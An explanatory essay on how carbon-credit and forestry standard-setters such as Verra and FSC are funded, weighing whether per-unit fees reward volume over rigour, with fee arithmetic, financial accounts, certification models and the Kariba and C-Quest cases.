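# How standard-setters are funded, and whether their funding rewards volume over quality

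## How standard-setters earn their money

Private standard-setters are organisations outside government that write voluntary rules for companies and projects, which usually follow them in return for the right to make some public claim. Verra, a nonprofit based in Washington, DC, writes the rules under which a project that avoids or removes greenhouse gas emissions may sell carbon credits, each standing for one tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which environmental groups, timber companies and human-rights groups founded in 1993, writes the rules for calling a forest well managed and licenses the tree logo that appears on paper and furniture. Similar bodies cover fish, coffee and cotton, and lately the safety practices of companies that build artificial intelligence. Because none of these bodies can raise taxes, they need other ways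 to pay for staff and consultations, and the money mostly comes from the companies their rules cover.

Does that arrangement make the rules more lenient, and does a fee on each certified unit reward a standard-setter for certifying a lot over certifying well? Under the fee schedule that Verra (2026) issued in July, a developer whose project claims to have kept 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere owes Verra 23 cents per tonne, or $23,000. If the project claimed 200,000 tonnes, the developer would owe $46,000. Verra also approved the procedure the developer used to count the tonnes, and its staff decide whether to accept the count.

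We need evidence to tell whether the extra $23,000 influences anyone at Verra. But we can understand the payment only alongside all the others in the system, some of which go in unexpected directions.

### One carbon credit, from listing to retirement

Certification involves four roles. The standard-setter (or scheme owner) writes the rules. In carbon markets, these include methodologies, the approved procedures for calculating how many credits a type of project earns. An auditor is a separate firm that checks a particular project or company against the rules. It is called a validation and verification body in carbon markets and a certification body in forestry. An accreditor approves and supervises the auditors. A registry records who holds each carbon credit. One organisation can fill more than one role; Verra, for example, sets standards and runs a registry.

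Suppose a company captures methane at a landfill, burns it, and expects to claim 100,000 tonnes a year. It opens an account in Verra's registry and asks Verra to list the project as being in preparation. It then hires an auditor to validate the design by checking that the project fits the methodology and that the planned measurements will support a claim. The company chooses this auditor and pays it directly, at a price they agree on. Once it has the auditor's report, the company asks Verra to register the project and pays for Verra's review.

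After the equipment has run for some time, the developer writes a monitoring report stating how many tonnes it claims, and pays an auditor again, this time to verify the figures. The report then goes to Verra with a $5,000 fee, half of which is an advance on the issuance levy. Verra's reviewers can approve the claim, reduce it or send it back. When the developer requests its credits, it pays the levy and Verra enters the credits in the registry. Account holders then pay two cents for each credit they transfer and two cents for each one they retire (take out of circulation to count against their own emissions).

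The bill for the landfill project's first batch, if the developer sells all the credits to one buyer who retires them, looks like this:

| Step | Who pays Verra | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an account, with the first year's maintenance | Developer | $1,500 |
| Listing the project | Developer | $1,500 |
| Review before registration | Developer | $3,750 |
| Review of the first verified claim | Developer | $5,000 |
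| Issuance levy on 100,000 tonnes, less the $2,500 advance | Developer | $20,500 |
| Transfer of 100,000 credits | Developer | $2,000 |
| Retirement of 100,000 credits | Buyer | $2,000 |
| **Total** | | **$36,250** |

The $36,250 total leaves out the auditor's charges, which do not go to Verra, and any account fees the buyer pays. Of that total, $27,000 rises with the number of tonnes. A project ten times as large would pay the same flat fees, so about 97% of its $279,250 bill would rise with tonnes. Verra's reviews of a large project therefore bring in very little by themselves, and the levy pays for nearly everything else Verra does.

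Some projects pay extra. A label certifying benefits to local communities and wildlife costs seven cents a credit. Projects using Verra's module for unplanned deforestation pay $10,000 plus 25 cents a hectare for an allocation of deforestation data, up to a ceiling of $150,000. A project covering 400,000 hectares therefore pays $110,000 before it claims any emission reductions. This charge rises with the project's area, regardless of how many credits it generates. Forest projects pay no levy on credits they set aside in a shared buffer as insurance against fire or later felling.

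Auditors pay Verra too. Each approved firm owes $5,000 a year to work under one Verra programme and $9,000 for three or more, and a firm that Verra has suspended must pay $10,000 when it applies for reinstatement. These fees do not depend on how many projects the firm passes. Auditors also pay to be assessed by an accreditor, usually a national body outside Verra such as the ANSI National Accreditation Board in the United States, and they need Verra's own approval as well. In January, Verra (2026) promised to publish scorecards of auditors' performance and described a new fee for developers who want their claims moved into a priority queue. It promised to spend the proceeds on more reviewers.

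### One FSC certificate, from sawmill to Bonn

Auditors, not FSC itself, issue FSC certificates. A forest management certificate goes to whoever grows and cuts the trees. A chain of custody certificate goes to companies that later own the wood and want to sell it as FSC-certified, such as sawmills, paper makers, printers and merchants.

A sawmill with sales of $20 million a year, for example, chooses an auditor and pays for the audit. The auditor inspects the mill, decides whether to grant the certificate, and enters the mill's turnover in an FSC database. FSC uses that figure to calculate its Annual Administration Fee and bills the auditor quarterly. The auditor recovers the money from the mill as a separate line on its own invoice. FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2023) made the auditor liable for the fee even if the mill failed to pay.

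FSC's *Annual Administration Fee (AAF)* (2024) contains the rates for 2025. A company that processes wood and has a turnover between $5 million and $25 million pays a base fee and a variable fee:

AAF = $1,525.44 + $90.03 × (turnover in millions − 5)

The mill, with a turnover of $20 million, owed $2,876 for 2025. FSC (2025) raised the fee by 5.7% from 1 January 2026 to match global inflation in 2024, so the mill owes about $3,040 for 2026, or roughly 1.5 cents per $100 of sales. A merchant that resells wood without altering it pays about $913 on the same turnover.

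Forest owners pay a fixed $10 per certificate plus a rate per hectare that depends on the type of forest. At the 2025 rates, 100,000 hectares of plantation cost $2,010 a year, the same area of natural tropical forest $210, and the same area managed purely for conservation $20. Small or lightly managed forests and community forests are exempt. FSC collected $69.9 million from the fee in 2024. To raise that from forests alone, at the plantation rate, it would have had to certify about 3.5 billion hectares, which is most of the forest on Earth. The money therefore comes overwhelmingly from mills, printers and merchants, and very little comes from the forest owners governed by FSC's best-known standard. The companies that do pay, however, have an obvious interest in a steady supply of certified wood.

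FSC also owns its accreditor, Assurance Services International (ASI), which approves and inspects the auditors and can suspend them. The auditors pay ASI for this oversight. ASI works for other certification schemes too, including the Marine Stewardship Council. FSC's *Consolidated Financial Statements* list ASI as a wholly owned subsidiary and include its earnings in the group's revenue. FSC is therefore more closely involved in overseeing its auditors than Verra is in accrediting its own, and it has a financial interest in ASI.

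### What the payments have in common, and where they differ

The 23 cents that Verra collects is an issuance levy, a fee for each credit issued. Gold Standard, a Geneva-based standard-setter that WWF and other environmental groups set up in 2003, also charges one. ACR, formerly the American Carbon Registry, doesn't charge for issuance. Instead, it collects an activation fee on each credit when the developer readies it for sale, so a developer can put off paying until it has a buyer. ACR's income still rises with every credit that reaches the market. The main difference from a levy is that developers can pay later, though they can also avoid the fee on credits that never sell.

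FSC's Annual Administration Fee is a certificate-holder fee, a recurring charge that rises with the size of the certified business or forest. A label royalty rises instead with sales of goods that carry the logo. The Marine Stewardship Council, a London-based charity that sets a standard for wild fisheries, gets most of its income from label royalties. A fishery seeking the certificate pays an auditor but pays the council nothing. Companies that put the council's blue label on products such as tinned tuna pay it a percentage of the sales. The council therefore earns no royalty from a certified fishery whose whole catch is sold without the label, however large the catch, but may earn a good deal from a popular supermarket product that carries it.

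Member dues are fixed payments that do not depend on the number of units certified. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, is funded this way. A buyer fee shifts the charge to the purchaser of the credit, as at Isometric, a registry for carbon removal. Foundations, governments and companies give grants, generally for a stated purpose and a few years at a time. A statutory levy is a charge that the law imposes on a whole class of companies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for instance, requires American listed companies to fund the private board that writes US accounting standards, whether or not they agree with its rules.

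In two of its smaller programmes, Verra pays the developer of a methodology a rebate whenever other people's projects earn units by using it. Under the programme for sustainable development benefits, the rebate is five cents a unit, up to $100,000. The developer therefore gains when the methodology is popular. The 2026 schedule has no such rebate for carbon credits.

### Three routes from money to leniency

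People who worry about fee-funded standards often have different mechanisms in mind. Three of them are worth considering separately, because a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

*Volume incentive* is the extra income a standard-setter earns from certifying one more unit. An organisation could get 90% of its budget from industry and have no volume incentive if the companies paid a flat annual fee. Verra earns 23 cents for each additional tonne claimed, and up to four cents more if the resulting credit is transferred once and retired.

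*Budget dependence* means relying on the governed companies for most income, whatever form the payment takes. A standard-setter that would have to dismiss half its staff if those companies stopped paying may avoid offending them, even though no single decision earns it money. Reserves and outside income weaken this pressure but not the volume incentive. A rich foundation that also charged 23 cents a tonne would still earn more by approving more tonnes.

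*Payer control* is payers' power to choose the board, vote on rules or leave. The first two powers depend on the organisation's constitution, and the third depends on whether payers have an alternative. A carbon developer that dislikes a Verra methodology may be able to take its next project to Gold Standard or ACR. A timber company that finds FSC too demanding can turn to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, the other large forestry scheme.

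This last power depends on how much the individual payer contributes. If a project claiming a million tonnes a year left Verra, Verra would lose $230,000 in levies, somewhat under 1% of its 2025 revenue. A forest-products company with a turnover of $10 billion would pay FSC about $162,000 at the 2025 rates, or 0.2% of FSC's 2024 revenue. Neither body depends on any one customer of that size. A threat to leave puts much pressure on them only if many companies make it together, or if one developer has many projects.

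The members who formally control FSC supply almost none of its money. In 2024 memberships and related fees brought in $290,000, under 0.4% of the group's revenue. Members vote in three chambers, environmental, social and economic, each with a third of the votes, so that timber interests cannot outvote everyone else. Control and funding are not completely separate, since a certified company can join the economic chamber, but paying a larger administration fee does not give it more votes.

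### The accounts

The figures below show how heavily Verra and FSC rely on their main source of income and how steady that income is. Verra's 2025 figures are unaudited, and its total revenue for earlier years is calculated from the levies' share or from the growth rate Verra has given.

| Organisation and year | Total revenue | Largest source | Other sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verra, 2021 | About $41 million | Issuance levies, $37.5 million (92%) | Other fees, grants | – |
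| Verra, 2023 | About $29 million | Issuance levies, about $23 million (nearly 80%) | Other fees, grants | – |
| Verra, 2024 | About $28 million | Fees and levies | Grants | Loss of about $19 million |
| Verra, 2025 | Above $30 million | Fees and levies | Grants and other development work, growing | Loss of about $1 million |
| FSC, 2023 | $71.3 million | Annual Administration Fee, $62.0 million (87%) | ASI, $7.6 million; memberships, $0.23 million; donations, $0.17 million | Surplus of $10.5 million |
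| FSC, 2024 | $81.0 million | Annual Administration Fee, $69.9 million (86%) | ASI, $8.4 million; memberships, $0.29 million; donations, $0.05 million | Surplus of $1.8 million |

Both organisations get most of their money from the businesses they certify, so their budgets depend on those businesses about equally, but their experience of that dependence has been very different.

Verra's income from levies fell by nearly two fifths between 2021 and 2023, but its spending did not fall with it. Verra (2026) reported that its revenue grew by close to double digits in 2025 and that it cut expenses by about a third. Working backwards, it must have spent about $47 million in 2024 against an income of $28 million. Mandy Rambharos, its chief executive, said that restoring financial stability was one of her most urgent priorities when she took the job, and spoke of "very tough decisions". Revenue grew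 in 2025 even though projects across the market were issuing fewer credits, helped by grants and, very probably, by the higher fees that Verra had introduced around the turn of the year.

If dependence on developers ever affects a standard-setter's judgement, it would probably do so in years like those. In 2025 Verra also shortened its project reviews by between 30% and 70%, depending on the type, and it aims to cut them by at least another 20% in 2026. Developers, who are its paying customers, had been asking for quicker reviews. Reviews may have become quicker because the reviewers had better software, which Verra had been introducing, or because they looked at less, and the accounts don't show which. The accounts do show that Verra cut its costs by a third in the same year. A sceptic may find that timing suspicious, though a defender can answer that slow reviews were never a sign of careful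 ones.

FSC's income has been much steadier. It made losses in 2016 and 2017 and has had a surplus every year since. Its net assets grew from $14.3 million at the end of 2014 to $55.8 million at the end of 2024, enough for about nine months of spending at the 2024 rate. The administration fee brought in nearly 13% more in 2024 than in 2023, partly, it seems, because of an 8.7% inflation adjustment that FSC had published the previous autumn, but the surplus shrank because costs rose by a third. With these reserves, FSC could cover the lost fees, at least for a while, if a fair number of certificate holders left over a dispute about strictness. Verra now reports strong cash reserves too, but two years earlier it was losing money at a rate that few nonprofits could sustain.

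Donations make up very little of FSC's income. They came to $49,000 in 2024, about what sixteen sawmills of the size described above would pay in fees. The Annual Administration Fee pays for writing standards and for multi-stakeholder governance, but also for marketing, trademark protection and opening new markets, so the work of keeping the label demanding shares a budget with the work of spreading it.

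The other three bodies follow broadly the same pattern but differ in who pays. Gold Standard and ACR depend on carbon credits much as Verra does, though ACR belongs to a larger nonprofit, Winrock International, which also has income from development work. The Marine Stewardship Council depends on consumer brands and retailers, which buy fish rather than catch it, so they want plenty of certified fish and a label that shoppers will keep trusting.

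### What one more unit is worth

Until recently, Verra charged only for the credits it approved, which gave it a financial incentive to approve more. In an update after it changed its fees, Verra said it would now base the charge on the tonnes a developer claims, regardless of how many it approves. It said the change was meant to make developers submit accurate and well-documented claims.

The change also removes most of the volume incentive for the people who review individual claims. Suppose the landfill developer claims 100,000 tonnes and Verra's reviewers accept only 50,000. The total levy stays at $23,000, and Verra spreads it over the smaller number of credits, at 46 cents each. On the old basis, at the same 23 cents, rejecting half the claim would have cost Verra $11,500. Now it costs about $2,000, the transfer and retirement fees Verra would have earned on the other 50,000 credits.

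Verra still has some financial incentive to approve claims. A developer owes the levy only when it requests credits, and the formula divides the total among the credits issued. If Verra rejects a claim outright, there are no credits to carry the levy, and Verra seems to be left with only the review fee. Verra now loses almost no revenue when it cuts a claim in half, but it still loses almost as much as before when it rejects one.

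The change also doesn't affect the methodologies, which determine how many tonnes a developer can claim. If a generous methodology allows the landfill 120,000 tonnes where a strict one would allow 80,000, Verra's levy is $27,600 instead of $18,400, and that difference recurs every year at every project using the methodology. Money is therefore now more likely to influence how Verra writes its rules than how it handles single claims.

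The new basis gives developers a weak reason to leave out doubtful tonnes. Each tonne claimed now costs 23 cents whether or not Verra accepts it, whereas a rejected tonne previously incurred no levy. But if credits sell for $5, adding a doubtful tonne still pays off whenever its chance of acceptance is better than about one in twenty, setting aside the risk to the developer's reputation.

FSC's incentive is different because it bases its fee on a company's turnover from all forest products, certified or not. If a sawmill raises the certified share of its timber from 10% to 90% and its total sales stay the same, its fee does not change. FSC also earns no more when an auditor finds that a larger part of the mill's wood qualifies. It gains when a company decides to become certified, stay certified, or bring more of its sites under the certificate.

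FSC's rates reinforce this because they fall steeply as turnover rises. A processor pays $660 per million dollars of turnover on the first million and $15 per million above two billion. At the 2025 rates, FSC earns an extra $990 a year when a certified mill grows from $20 million to $40 million in sales, but $2,876 from a second certified mill with sales of $20 million. Verra, by contrast, charges developers the same levy on every tonne.

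FSC has a financial reason to keep its certification requirements low enough to attract new mills and keep existing ones, but no direct financial reason to be generous about how much of a mill's wood counts as certified. A system that charges this way has no close counterpart to over-crediting, which means issuing more credits than the tonnes a project actually avoided or removed. The corresponding danger is a forest standard or audit that hardly anyone fails.

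## The case that per-unit fees reward volume

The sharpest criticism of per-unit fees concerns carbon markets. In early 2023 newspapers and academics alleged that many forest and cookstove projects were selling credits for savings that had never happened. For its analysis *Do offset registry revenue models offer perverse incentives to over-credit?* (2023), the trade news service Carbon Pulse put that question to critics and standard-setters. Danny Cullenward, a research fellow at American University, answered that per-credit fees "encourage maximum credit issuance and financially discourage efforts to restrict over-crediting". Cullenward didn't think it helped that most of the standard-setters are nonprofits. A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it still needs income to pay good salaries, develop new programmes and keep its market share.

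Peter Riggs, a director of the climate justice group Pivot Point, objected that a standard-setter's pay should not depend on its own assessment, whether or not the standard-setter makes a profit. Thomas Day, of the think tank NewClimate Institute, said that paying by the credit was supposed to produce as many climate projects as possible at the lowest cost, but it produced a race to the bottom in the integrity of credits. He said over-crediting is only one form of that decline.

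Cullenward added a qualification, calling methodologies and revenue models "symptoms of broader quality problems, not the root causes of those problems". Cullenward thought the bigger problem was that nobody meaningfully regulated the market. If that is right, replacing the levy with a flat charge would remove one bad incentive, but developers would still write methodologies and hire their own auditors. Franck Gbaguidi, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, denied that the fee caused over-crediting at all and blamed unrealistic assumptions, inconsistent methodologies and too little review of either. A critic could reply that the fee helps explain why standard-setters were slow to fix these problems.

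In *Offsetting Accountability*, written for the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S., Ostfeld (2025) made a broader case, with Verra as the main example. Ostfeld argued that developers, auditors and Verra depend on one another for income, and that all three earn more when more credits reach the market. Ostfeld also objected to who sits on Verra's board and committees. In 2024 one advisory group included a representative of Volkswagen ClimatePartner, and Volkswagen is among the largest buyers of carbon credits.

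Ostfeld wants to fund certifiers with income that doesn't depend on per-credit fees, and to bar companies with a direct stake in the issuance or sale of credits from certifiers' boards. The first remedy addresses the incentive to issue more credits, and the second addresses payers' control over certifiers. A standard-setter could adopt both and still get its whole budget from developers.

### What a stricter rule costs

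The core of the argument fits into one equation:

R = F + f × N(s)

R is the standard-setter's revenue. F is its fixed income, such as grants and flat account fees, f is the fee per unit, and N is the number of units it certifies, which depends on the strictness of its rules, s. If it tightens the rules from s₁ to s₂, its revenue changes by:

ΔR = f × [N(s₂) − N(s₁)]

If stricter rules reduce the number of units, N, the standard-setter loses the per-unit fee, f, on each lost unit. A fixed grant, F, doesn't change this loss because the grant doesn't depend on N.

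A standard-setter that charges per tonne loses more income by correcting over-crediting when the over-crediting is worse. Suppose 100 projects use the same Verra methodology and each claims 100,000 tonnes a year. At the current levy of 23 cents a tonne, Verra collects $2.3 million a year. If researchers then show that the true saving is 80,000 tonnes per project, and Verra rewrites the methodology to match, its levy income falls by $460,000 a year, to $1.84 million. If the true saving were only 10,000 tonnes per project, the correction would cost Verra $2.07 million a year.

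Few people in the system have a reason to press for the change. The old rule gives developers more credits to sell and buyers a larger supply, while an auditor who objects may lose a client. Over-crediting harms people who live with a warmer climate, and they aren't customers of anyone involved.

Mary Grady, who ran the part of Winrock International that operates ACR, told Carbon Pulse that ACR earns no activation fee on tonnes it deducts for uncertainty, for leakage (emissions that a project pushes elsewhere) or for the insurance buffer. ACR therefore loses a fee, 15 cents at the time, on each extra tonne it deducts out of caution. Grady offered this in ACR's defence, and it does also mean that ACR makes no money from credits nobody can sell.

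The equation works for FSC too, if N stands for certified companies weighted by their turnover.

This argument assumes that N falls as s rises. In the example, Verra would need 25 more projects, at 80,000 tonnes each, to make up for the stricter methodology. It might get them if buyers paid enough extra for the better credits. A standard-setter can also act against its financial interest, as Verra did in 2019. According to CarbonPlan's *Verra should address its hydropower offsets problem*, it stopped accepting new grid-connected hydropower projects that year, except small ones in the least developed countries. It had issued credits to 197 hydropower projects in the preceding decade. The equation gives the direction of the financial incentive, but we need other evidence to learn how often standard-setters follow it.

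### When developers can choose the rules

Competition raises the cost of being strict. If the new methodology in the example also drives ten of the 100 projects to a rival, the total falls to 7.2 million tonnes and Verra's annual loss grows from $460,000 to $644,000. Those ten projects may continue over-crediting with the rival, in which case Verra loses more revenue for a smaller reduction in over-crediting. Carbon Pulse reported that the analysis firm AlliedOffsets was tracking 17 registries by 2023, though Verra alone had issued about 72% of all voluntary credits.

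Developers can also choose among methodologies. Ostfeld cites *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets* (West, Bomfim and Haya, 2024) for the finding that one forest project could earn up to 14 times more credits under one methodology than under another, but the paper's finding is slightly different.

A forest project earns credits for the difference between actual deforestation and a baseline, which is a forecast of deforestation without the project. West and colleagues rebuilt the baselines of four working projects under the four Verra methodologies that most such projects had used. They made seven versions for each project by varying the options the methodologies allowed. The figures below show the predicted forest loss under each baseline, in hectares, up to 2017 for Peru, 2018 for Brazil and 2020 for the other two.

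| Project | Lowest baseline | Highest baseline | Highest ÷ lowest | Official baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 363 | 8,713 | 24.0 | 4,547 |
| Peru | 3,092 | 77,943 | 25.2 | 26,528 |
| Democratic Republic of Congo | 11,271 | 60,512 | 5.4 | 66,896 (estimated) |
| Colombia | 931 | 3,166 | 3.4 | 8,735 |

The average ratio across the four projects is therefore 14, and the largest is about 25. These ratios also compare baselines rather than credits, which can differ by more. If 100 hectares of the Brazilian forest had disappeared, the project would have earned credits for 263 hectares under the lowest baseline and 8,613 under the highest, nearly 33 times as many.

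All four methodologies belonged to Verra, which limits what the study can add to the critics' argument about competition. It can't show that registries undercut one another, but it does show how much a developer could gain without leaving Verra. Verra would also collect more in levies if the developer chose the option that yielded more credits. Much of the variation in results didn't require a change of methodology. Two of the four let developers choose the software that predicts where deforestation will happen, and in Brazil that choice made an enormous difference.

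West and colleagues found that 23 of their 28 alternative baselines were lower than the official ones, as we would expect if developers had used this freedom to earn more. But some of the gap came from differences in data, and for the Congolese project the researchers drew a new comparison area because the official one was about 650 kilometres away. Verra introduced a replacement methodology in November 2023, and Ostfeld reports that outside researchers consider its baselines an improvement.

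*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) examines how lenient certifiers are likely to be when their customers can shop around. In the model, someone who needs a certifier's endorsement to persuade others, such as the sponsor of a new technology, chooses a certifier. The certifier studies the product and decides whether to endorse it, and users then decide whether to adopt it. Certifiers differ in how much they care about the sponsor's interests relative to the users'. A certifier sympathetic to the sponsor will endorse some products that leave users worse off.

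The sponsor does best with the most lenient certifier that users will still believe, because users know who is lenient and would ignore an endorsement from a certifier that is too lenient. Suppose the value of a carbon credit to a buyer, after subtracting the price, is equally likely to be anything from −$6 to +$4, and only a certifier can find out a particular credit's value. Without certification the average credit is worth −$1, so nobody buys. A certifier that rejects everything below −$4 passes credits worth between −$4 and +$4. Their average value is zero, which is just enough for a buyer to go ahead. The developer, who is the sponsor here, picks that certifier, and half the credits that pass are worth less to the buyer than their price.

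If buyers trusted this type of project more, and put the range at −$3 to +$7, they would buy without screening and the developer could use a certifier that rejects nothing. If they distrusted it, and put the range at −$9 to +$1, the developer would need a certifier that rejects four fifths of the projects it reviews. In this model, then, sponsors of trusted products will go to lenient certifiers, and sponsors of doubtful ones will have to accept strict ones.

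On this account, shopping around lowers standards only to the least strict level that buyers still trust. The critics' argument for a race to the bottom also assumes that many buyers don't much care whether a credit is sound. An airline that only wants to advertise carbon-neutral flights gets the same use from a credit whether or not the forest was ever in danger, at least until a journalist investigates. With such buyers, almost nothing keeps standards from falling further.

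The basic model also takes as given how much the certifier favours sponsors or users, and the critics' point about fees helps explain what shapes that preference. *Certifying New Technologies* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) showed that a standard-setter is an effective certifier only if it gives enough weight to users' interests, though closeness to users may deter sponsors. A levy that sponsors pay on each unit gives the standard-setter a reason to favour sponsors instead.

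Sellers can shop among certifiers more easily when rejections are kept secret. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) model rejected sellers moving down a pecking order of certifiers, and find reasons for certifiers to keep the rejections private, one of them being that sellers want to avoid the stigma. Ostfeld complains that carbon registries rarely disclose failed audits, so buyers cannot tell whether a project passed at the first attempt.

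### Kariba

The Kariba project began in 2011 to protect a huge area of forest in Zimbabwe. Carbon Green Investments owned it, and South Pole, a Swiss company, developed and sold its credits. Carbon Pulse reported that South Pole first estimated a saving of 52 million tonnes, according to filings that the investigative newsroom SourceMaterial found, and that Verra eventually approved 197 million. Ostfeld attributes the jump to VM0009, one of the four methodologies in the table above. Wildlife Works, which also develops forest projects, wrote VM0009 with a firm called ecoPartners. The methodology fits a curve to past deforestation, and West and colleagues point out that this curve can climb steeply in a project's first years.

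The higher estimate added 145 million tonnes over the project's planned 30 years. Verra's levy has changed several times, and in 2023 Carbon Pulse listed rates of 2.5 to 14 cents a tonne, depending on volume. At an illustrative 10 cents, the extra tonnes would have earned Verra $14.5 million, or about $480,000 a year. Verra charges no levy on tonnes that go into the insurance buffer, and excluding those, about 12% of Kariba's total, lowers the sum to roughly $12.8 million.

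Verra collected far less than that, because the 197 million tonnes were a forecast. By October 2023, when it suspended the project after an exposé in *The New Yorker*, Verra had issued 26,822,953 credits. It finished reviewing the carbon accounting in September 2025 and concluded that 15,220,520 of those credits, or 57%, were excess. The comparison area had lost far less forest than the baseline predicted. At 10 cents each, the excess credits would have brought Verra about $1.5 million.

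Companies had already used 10.3 million of the excess credits to make claims about their emissions, and Verra left those valid. It asked Carbon Green Investments to buy and cancel 15.2 million credits from other projects, and invited holders of the 4.9 million unused excess credits to cancel them. It also cancelled the 5 million credits Kariba had put into the buffer, and permanently removed another 10 million tonnes that auditors had verified but Verra had not yet turned into credits. A second review, which ended in 2026, covered trophy hunting, financial compliance and the sharing of income with local communities. The auditors found no evidence of a breach in those areas, though Verra acknowledged that they could only reconsider what they had seen during their original audits.

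South Pole had insisted in *Kariba REDD+ has not over-issued, nor will it ever over-issue, carbon credits* (2023) that the methodology corrected itself. Every ten years the project had to compare its forecast with actual results and deduct any excess from later credits. In *Response to Verra's final update on its Section 6 review* (2026), the company maintained that it had applied VM0009 correctly and that the correction failed only because Carbon Green Investments withdrew the project in 2024. South Pole also gave up 2.5 million credits it still held.

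It has a point about the design, but a correction after ten years lets a developer sell credits first, and Verra's rules let this developer leave before it had made up for any of the excess credits. Badgley, Allen and Chay (2025), in *Verra doesn't have a good solution for excess crediting*, argue that other developers now have a reason to do the same. They estimate that replacing the 10.3 million used credits would cost about $37 million, at $3.60 each. Verra had begun the year with less than $24 million in net assets.

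The strength of the volume incentive depends on who pays for mistakes. If Verra had to replace each bad credit itself at $3.60, one mistake would wipe out the 10-cent levy on 36 credits, so it would have a strong financial reason to be careful. Under the present rules, it collects the levy and asks the developer to cover the loss. Still, none of these accounts shows that anyone at Verra approved VM0009, or Kariba's use of it, for the money.

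### C-Quest

Ken Newcombe was chief executive of C-Quest Capital, which earned credits by distributing more efficient cookstoves, mainly in Africa. According to Ostfeld, he sat on Verra's board from 2007 to 2023. In 2020 Verra adopted a cookstove methodology that Newcombe and colleagues at C-Quest had written.

Federal prosecutors in New York announced criminal charges on 2 October 2024, accusing Newcombe of scheming to submit altered data to obtain credits worth millions of dollars (Varona, 2024, *Former C-Quest Capital CEO Indicted For Carbon Credit Fraud*). Prosecutors allege in the indictment that Newcombe favoured the new methodology, believing it would earn C-Quest more credits than the existing ones, according to REDD-Monitor's *Conflicts of interest and Verra's cancellation of 5 million C-Quest cookstove carbon*. Newcombe and the other defendant, Tridip Goswami, the former head of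 C-Quest's carbon accounting team, deny the charges.

A judge postponed the trial in December 2024 while Newcombe underwent cancer treatment (Carbon Pulse, *Poor health of former CQC executive Newcombe delays US fraud trial*, 2024) and later declined a government request to speed up the case (Quantum Commodity Intelligence, *Judge declines US govt. request to speed up C-Quest case*, 2025). No verdict appears to have followed.

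Separately from the trial, Verra reviewed 22 of C-Quest's projects and determined in October 2024 that Verra had issued 5,004,915 credits too many. C-Quest had the same number cancelled. REDD-Monitor puts Verra's levy that year at 20 cents a credit. At that rate, Verra would have collected about $1 million on the excess credits.

Mandy Rambharos, who became Verra's chief executive after Newcombe had left the board, told the *Financial Times* that the board seat was "not inappropriate". Verra asks board members to disclose conflicts and sometimes to step aside, and Rambharos said that a seat gives a developer no advantage under the rules. Adriaan Korthuis of the consultancy Climate Focus thought that Newcombe should have left much earlier but that Verra had probably gained a lot from such an experienced member.

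The C-Quest case is better evidence of payers' control over standard-setters than of the effect of fees. A developer's chief executive could have influenced a standard-setter from its board even if grants had funded the standard-setter entirely. And if the prosecutors are right, C-Quest falsified its data, which it could also have done under a strict methodology. The levy matters here mainly because Verra stood to earn more from the generous methodology that C-Quest wanted.

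### Paying to go first

Verra's priority queue, introduced as a pilot, adds another charge that rises with the size of the claim. Under the terms for the period to September 2026, a developer paid $10,000 to move a claim of under 100,000 tonnes up the queue, $25,000 for 100,000 to 300,000 tonnes, and $50,000 for anything larger. The developer also paid a deposit towards the issuance levy, equal to half the expected amount or $50,000, whichever was less. A landfill project claiming 100,000 tonnes would have paid $25,000 for priority, more than the $23,000 it would owe in levies at the July rate.

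Joining the priority queue also committed the developer to request every credit that Verra approved. Developers can otherwise put off a request, and the levy that comes with it, until they want the credits. Approving a claim in the priority queue therefore brings Verra the full levy without that delay. A critic would add that Verra will not want to disappoint a developer who has just paid it $50,000 for speed.

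Verra responds that the priority fee buys only an earlier start. Its reviewers follow the same procedures as for any other claim, with the same target times once the technical review begins, and Verra doesn't guarantee approval. Only projects that had already been through at least one verification were eligible, and Verra said that other developers' reviews would not suffer. The priority fee depends on the tonnes claimed, so it doesn't fall if a reviewer cuts the claim.

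These safeguards protect individual reviews if the ordinary procedure is strict enough. Verra changed that procedure in November 2024 by matching its reviews to each project's risk, and it reports that the change shortened review cycles by 50% to 80%. That suggests Verra saved some of the time by spending less of it on projects it considered low-risk. At a webinar in April, Verra (2026) promised to keep getting faster without lowering its standards.

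## The case that reputation keeps fee-funded standards strict

Defenders of fee-funded standards would say that Verra has good commercial reasons to keep that promise. An airline buys a carbon credit because other people believe in it, so a standard-setter that approves bad credits this year may have fewer to charge for later. Defenders also say that nobody else has offered to pay for the standards.

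### What the standard-setters answered

In 2023 Carbon Pulse asked the main carbon registries whether per-credit fees encourage over-crediting. David Antonioli, then Verra's chief executive, said Verra had not considered another model. He would have looked at an offer to cover Verra's costs for many years, but said "you've got to keep the lights on". Jamie Ballantyne, Gold Standard's marketing director, said no philanthropist, government or company would fund certification for a commercial market, and that a levy per unit is the standard way to pay for certifying commodities. Gold Standard had seen no evidence that its fees led to over-crediting. Mary Grady of ACR knew of no alternative that the market would accept, and expected any alternative to draw similar criticism.

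Grady's reply is the hardest to dismiss, since anyone who pays for a standard probably wants something from it. Ballantyne's is weaker, because FSC certifies a commodity, timber, without charging a levy per unit. Gold Standard saw no evidence of harm, but that doesn't mean much either, because it charges for its credits and has no free ones to compare them with.

Mandy Rambharos, Verra's current chief executive, has relied more on its mission. The Dutch news outlet Follow the Money had written that a fee of 18 euro cents per credit gave Verra a financial interest in not being too strict. In *To the Editor of Follow the Money*, Rambharos called this offensive and replied that Verra is a nonprofit with a climate mission, which invests in its methodologies "without a view on revenue". The theoretical article *Honest versus Misleading Certification* models a certifier that cares about both its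 own revenue and social welfare, and finds that its incentive to mislead consumers grows with the weight it puts on revenue. A sincere mission therefore weakens the financial incentive, but would remove it only if the organisation didn't care about money at all. Verra has to care about money because it has recently made losses.

Verra has also had to defend letting developers pay their own auditors. In its July 2025 post *Beyond the Headlines*, Verra pointed out that companies pay for their own financial audits and food safety inspections, and asked, "Who else would?" It added that projects differ so much that developers and auditors have to negotiate each price. According to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Verra had earlier rejected a proposal to assign auditors at random, on the grounds that bringing one in from outside the region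 could double the cost.

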